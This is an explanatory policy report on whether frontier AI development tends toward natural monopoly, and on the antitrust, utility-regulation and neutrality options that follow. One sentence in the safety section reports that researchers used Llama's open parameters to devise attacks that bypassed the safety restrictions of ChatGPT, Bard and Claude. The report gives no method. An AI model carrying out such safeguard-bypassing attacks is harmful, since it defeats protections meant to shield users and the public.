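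Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a law review article from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue that buying data is feasible. Developers can license it from publishers and brokers, collect it from the web or generate it artificially. Investors will pay for it if the business looks promising, as they would for any other capital cost. Abbott and Marar also argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. For example, a system for recognising faces in a large American city will work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one race or sex. Google's vast store of user data did not stop OpenAI from overtaking it in chatbots.

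This is a good answer to the claim that newcomers cannot enter, but Narechania also worried about what happens afterwards, when the company with the most users learns fastest. Abbott and Marar report mixed evidence on this. Claude's user base was growing faster than ChatGPT's in early 2025. But in December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's models, together held 73.9% of the chatbot market, less than a percentage point below their share three months earlier.

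Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, offer a formal model in which data feedback can tip the market. A firm's stock of useful data, D, changes according to

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

where Q is how much customers use its model, η is the useful data gained from each unit of use, and μ is the rate at which data goes out of date. More data improves the model, which attracts more use. Pulling the other way, part of the value of every firm's model wears off as rivals advance.

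Zhang and Zhang simulated four firms, one of which began with 10% more data than the others. When η/μ was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and each firm ended with a quarter of the market. Above 1.5, the leader eventually took the whole market. They suggest that newer training methods are pushing the industry over the threshold, but they do not measure the ratio. They chose their baseline of 1.2 because it lies below the threshold.

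The threshold is too unreliable to use as an estimate. The paper's formula for it contains the term ηQ/μD, which always equals 1 when the stock of data is steady. With the paper's baseline values, the formula then predicts that the market will tip whatever the ratio η/μ is, which contradicts the simulation. The model also assumes that a firm gets data only from its own customers. This leaves out both the data markets that Abbott and Marar describe and the practice environments that Goldstein and Salib consider decisive. The model explains clearly how tipping could happen, but it provides no evidence that AI is close to tipping.

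### AI-accelerated research

Fast following works only if the followers can keep up. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory's models help to build their successors. This loop would make it harder for followers to keep up if it sped up the leader more than its rivals.

The best evidence on the loop comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although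 other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that METR's explanations concern measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The 1.4 figure therefore does not establish whether rivals are accelerating as much as Anthropic.

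Anthropic seems to believe that it knows things its rivals do not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy makes it more expensive for rivals to catch up, because they have to rediscover the kind of information that DeepSeek published.

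At least in public, the leading companies were still close together in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, with Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the index, but a single record does not show whether rivals are falling behind.

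The same lag in months leaves open models further behind in capability when the frontier moves faster. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. If their doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to about three. But Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

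A lasting difference in research speed could be decisive. In another of Zhang and Zhang's simulations, one of four identical firms permanently raised its research investment by half relative to revenue, and within five years it had almost the whole market. But the other three never changed their investment in response. Real rivals have their own strong models to use for research, and they can often buy access to the leader's. Even a newcomer with neither can download a model about three months behind the public frontier.

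## Antitrust, utility regulation or waiting

Whether AI is a natural monopoly affects which legal tools could work. US antitrust law restricts conduct, such as fixing prices with a rival or buying up competitors. As McNish points out, a company with a true natural monopoly can dominate without such conduct, through lower costs alone. A court would then have nothing to forbid, and the government would have to regulate the company, build a public alternative or wait for the technology to change. If the market is concentrated but not a natural monopoly, antitrust may be enough, and regulating developers like power companies could protect the incumbents.

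### Keeping the market open to rivals

Vipra and Korinek propose two tracks. On the first, competition authorities keep the frontier market contestable. They would try to stop companies from deliberately making it more concentrated than is required by costs that no regulator can change, but they would not try to choose the number of developers, which depends partly on those costs.

Most of this work concerns ties between stages of production. An authority reviewing a merger would ask whether the merger makes computing power more expensive for other developers, and whether it favours some of the businesses that build on the model. Looser ties can have the same effect. For example, OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which may have put them ahead of their competitors. Vipra and Korinek also want stronger powers to block acquisitions, because a buyer can take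 a start-up's intellectual property before an authority undoes the deal.

Predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals and then raising prices, is harder to police. Vipra and Korinek suggest that authorities begin by regularly collecting cost data from developers. But Narechania and Sitaraman explain that a US plaintiff must also show that the company could probably recoup its losses later. That depends on how easily new rivals can enter, which is also at issue in the natural-monopoly dispute. Recoupment is unlikely if followers can match a frontier model within months, because new rivals will appear once prices rise. It is plausible if the surviving companies are safe from entry, but the rivals they undercut may go out of business before anyone can prove it.

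Other antitrust claims are also difficult to win. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for broadband lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale, and so no duty to offer them terms on which they could compete. A model developer is in a similar position when it sells a start-up access to its model and competes with the start-up's product. The essential-facilities doctrine would require a monopolist to share what competitors cannot feasibly copy, but the Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine.

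As a last resort, Vipra and Korinek would break companies up by function, as the US government did with AT&T. For instance, investors in frontier developers might have to stay out of the markets for computing power or search. This would limit a developer's influence over neighbouring markets, but it would not create a second developer at the frontier.

### Standards, access and prices

Vipra and Korinek's second track is for markets where competition is too weak to protect customers. Regulators could make developers limit outages, protect privacy, submit to safety audits and disclose how their models perform. They could also make it easier to switch suppliers, as Open Banking rules do for bank customers. An access rule could follow the US Federal Power Act, which bars utilities from giving any customer an undue preference. Developers might eventually need a licence that depends on meeting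 such conditions.

Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* had already proposed adapting rate and service regulation in this way, to limit intrusive data collection and prevent algorithmic redlining, in which automated decisions deny services to particular groups or neighbourhoods. People often exchange their data for a free service, so a limit on collection resembles a limit on price. The duty to serve customers on equal terms provides grounds for challenging discriminatory results.

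Market power can make such problems worse. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a company that dominates cancer-diagnosis software and spends little on accuracy because hospitals have no good alternative. But competing products could share a bias if their developers trained them on the same flawed records. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that neither competition nor regulation is sure to fix these problems.

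Vipra and Korinek have more doubts about price caps. A regulator may not know the monopolist's costs or what return is fair. A generous cap encourages overinvestment, while political pressure for a low one can lead to underinvestment or worse quality. Costs also change quickly. A cap fixed at GPT-4's original price, for example, would soon have been too high to have any effect.

The monopolist could instead propose prices for approval, but the regulator would still have to judge them against the company's own figures. It would also have to forecast demand, because average cost falls as the market grows. And it would have to decide whether customers should pay for failed experiments and research on the next model, which may cost more than training the current one.

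### Competition, concentration and safety

Vipra and Korinek argue that both competition and concentration can make AI less safe. Developers in a close race may neglect safety research and release models too early. A government can also monitor a few companies more easily than many. Open models add another risk because outsiders can study their parameters. Researchers used Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

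A monopolist has less reason to hurry, but it could use its larger profits, and its bargaining power over suppliers of chips and talent, to build more dangerous models sooner. It could also lobby against safety rules. If much of the economy relied on its model, a single fault could disrupt many industries at once.

We can't derive an ideal number of developers from these arguments. The balance depends on how much a leader devotes to caution and to speed, and Vipra and Korinek do not try to measure it. They want safety standards in either case. One of their ideas is that frontier developers might have to invest a proportionate amount in safety research, much as large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks.

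Safety oversight does not depend on a finding of natural monopoly. An auditor can test whether a model helps people make weapons without deciding what it should cost or who may build products on it. But safety rules can affect competition. Vipra and Korinek note that many compliance costs are fixed, which makes them easier for large companies to bear. A $50 million audit would take 5% of annual revenue from a developer with sales of $1 billion, but 0.1% from one with sales of $50 billion.

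### Chips, cloud and public options

Narechania and Sitaraman extend the case for regulation beyond models to the chips and cloud computing they run on. They consider both markets highly concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominating the cloud. Open models do not solve this problem, since they still need computers to run on. Cloud companies can also profit from open software at its developers' expense. In 2019, for example, Amazon began competing with MongoDB, an open-source database, by launching a service based on it.

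One remedy is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped US railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. A similar rule could keep cloud companies out of the model business. It would be relatively easy to enforce, because a regulator would only have to check what a company owns, not how it treats each customer. But developers such as Google would lose any efficiencies from running both businesses together. A nondiscrimination rule would let them keep those efficiencies but require equal treatment of outside customers, which is much harder to monitor.

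Public money can also shape the market. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such subsidies may entrench leading firms unless officials consider competition when awarding grants.

They also support public options, such as a government cloud that competes with private ones. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* suggests that this could set a baseline for fair prices. If the public service sold computing time near cost, private providers would have to match its price or offer something better, and no regulator would need to calculate their costs. But the public service would need enough chips to take on private providers' dissatisfied customers. According to Economic Security Project's *Public Options*, nine governments, including those of India, Japan and the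 United States, are pursuing some form of public AI, though not all are building their own services.

In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) divides the choice of tools into deciding which layers of the industry need regulation and which parts of utility law suit each one. Utilities tend to provide services that many other activities depend on, under conditions that weaken competition. Natural monopoly is one such condition, but network effects or high switching costs can also qualify. On Sitaraman's account, AI could therefore warrant utility regulation even if it is not a natural monopoly.

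Researchers at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, have matched regulatory tools to layers of the AI industry in more detail. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the accelerator's collection of summaries, lists structural separation, neutrality and interoperability for the cloud. For models, it recommends a neutrality rule like the one net-neutrality advocates want for broadband.

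Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"* explains how Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan would apply that rule. A developer that sells other companies access to its model would not be allowed to discriminate unreasonably among similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive nearly 90% of revenue in this market, and all three also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Ramzanali and Rajan's case study is Windsurf, a coding start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy the start-up.

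The case also shows that much would depend on what "similar" means. Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to join its main rival is not in the same position as an independent one, and a regulator would have to decide whether that difference justified cutting the start-up off. Neutrality also wouldn't hold down prices in general, because a developer could comply by charging everyone more.

### The case for waiting

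Goldstein and Salib oppose utility regulation even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. Under such regulation, as they describe it, the government lets one company dominate, then sets its quality standards or takes bids to meet a specification. Someone must therefore decide in advance what a better model would look like. Leading researchers disagree about how to build one, so Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They believe the resulting innovation is worth far more than the duplicated investment.

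Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power encourages innovation, as a patent does. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. If rivals copy a better product immediately, inventing it may not pay, but a company with no rivals has little reason to improve. Innovation is therefore highest at a "sweet spot" of moderate competition. Goldstein and Salib cite Aghion and Howitt's original growth model for this, but the idea comes from a 2005 paper that Aghion and Howitt published with three other economists.

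Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's market, with about four frontier developers and followers a few months behind, may be close to optimal. This is a guess, since they do not measure how more or less competition would change innovation. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* goes further and rejects judging a market by its number of firms, arguing that companies innovate in order to change the market's structure.

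The innovation argument is strongest against price caps and limits on entry. It is weaker against separation, neutrality and interoperability rules, which leave newcomers free to experiment. Narechania and Sitaraman count these rules among the tools of utility law, whereas Goldstein and Salib mostly use the term to mean managed monopoly. Goldstein and Salib accept that measures meant to increase competition fit their analysis, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

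There is still disagreement about where regulation would affect innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman credit nondiscrimination rules for internet lines with helping online applications flourish. They also cite research on "kill zones", markets in which investors avoid start-ups because a dominant platform is likely to drive them out of business. A neutrality rule might reduce what a developer earns from its model while encouraging others to build on it.

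Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public AI developer would achieve much, because private investment is already enormous and the government might have to match Meta's rumoured $100 million pay packages to hire the best engineers. They would support a public project with a specific goal that companies neglect. Their argument is stronger against a state-run frontier laboratory than against a public cloud, which wouldn't need to build the best model, although it would compete for the same scarce chips. Narechania and Sitaraman propose cooperative governance, which would share profits with users, but the developers are spending everything they earn on research, leaving no profits to share.

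For now, then, Goldstein and Salib think that the best policy may be to do nothing.

### The risks of delay

Narechania and Sitaraman reply with the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book on controlling technology. Governments at first know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they understand it, the industry may be powerful enough to block regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman favor acting early because they think AI's basic market structure is already clear and stable.

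That claim has held up poorly for models, since the rise of DeepSeek and reinforcement learning soon changed the market. It is more persuasive for chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib agree that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the model market, though they note that Google's own chips now challenge Nvidia's.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November that an AI crash like the collapses of the railway era could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026). The sums at risk are large. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion in 2026 alone.

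If revenue fell short of investors' expectations, developers that rely on outside funding would probably run out of money first. Companies with large profits from search, advertising or cloud services could then buy those developers' models and hire their staff cheaply. Merger law might not prevent this, because US authorities can allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail. Some proposals therefore focus on preparing for a crisis. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, urged Congress to strengthen financial oversight before one occurs and to stop a bailout that was "arguably already underway". The Vanderbilt researchers have prepared reforms for after a crisis, including turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

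Competition could survive a bust. Newcomers might buy chips and data centres at a discount, and Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could support later innovation. But a model soon becomes obsolete if nobody can afford to improve it. Wheeler's warning is a good reason to prepare stricter merger rules and to watch the ties between cloud companies and developers. It is a weaker argument for price caps, which would leave small developers with less money to survive a downturn.

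### What a regulator would have to show

McNish's five-part test is a more demanding standard for regulators than Sitaraman's list of common features. McNish applies it to a particular asset or service rather than a whole company, so Google's index of the web might qualify even if its search engine did not. The table applies the test to frontier models.

| Requirement | Evidence for frontier models |
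|---|---|
| Economies of scale or network effects that do not run out | Training costs favour scale, but network effects are weak |
| Little difference between competing products | Some customers prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics |
| A natural-monopoly part that can be separated from the rest | Developers already sell access to models separately from their chatbots |
| A long enough record as an apparent natural monopoly | OpenAI's clear lead of 2023 had shrunk sharply by 2024 |
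| A social purpose that justifies regulation | Plausible if many businesses come to depend on a few models |

On this evidence, frontier models fail at least the second and fourth requirements. Whether they meet the third is also less certain than it looks, because a developer that uses customers' work to train its next model cannot cleanly separate the model from its applications.

McNish sets a high bar for regulation because it can entrench inefficiency and delay innovation. McNish deliberately chooses to wait for a long record, which exposes the test to Narechania and Sitaraman's objection that incumbents use the time to gain political power. A government could reduce that risk by collecting cost data and reviewing mergers in the meantime, since neither requires proof of a natural monopoly.

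### The legal position in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the US Congress had yet to make the larger decisions about AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), published on November 16, describes a choice between two possible coalitions. One would curb the large technology companies and slow AI development, and the other would promote American leadership and wider use of AI. In February, Wheeler's *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. Wheeler considered legislation necessary but risky, because lawmakers tend to imagine the future in terms of what they already know.

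Utility-style rules for AI would also break with recent practice. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* observes that no one has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades. In 2022, Congress considered a bill to restrict the conduct of large online platforms but did not pass it. Ramzanali and Rajan's AI neutrality rule is a draft for Congress to adopt.

Courts can sometimes open access without new legislation. In September 2025, a federal judge in the antitrust case over Google's search business ordered the company to share some of its search index data with competitors. But that order followed a finding that Google had broken the law, and a developer that leads only because its costs are lower would not face such a finding.

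The European Union has gone further on safety. Its AI Act regulates risky uses of the technology, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act does not set the prices developers charge.
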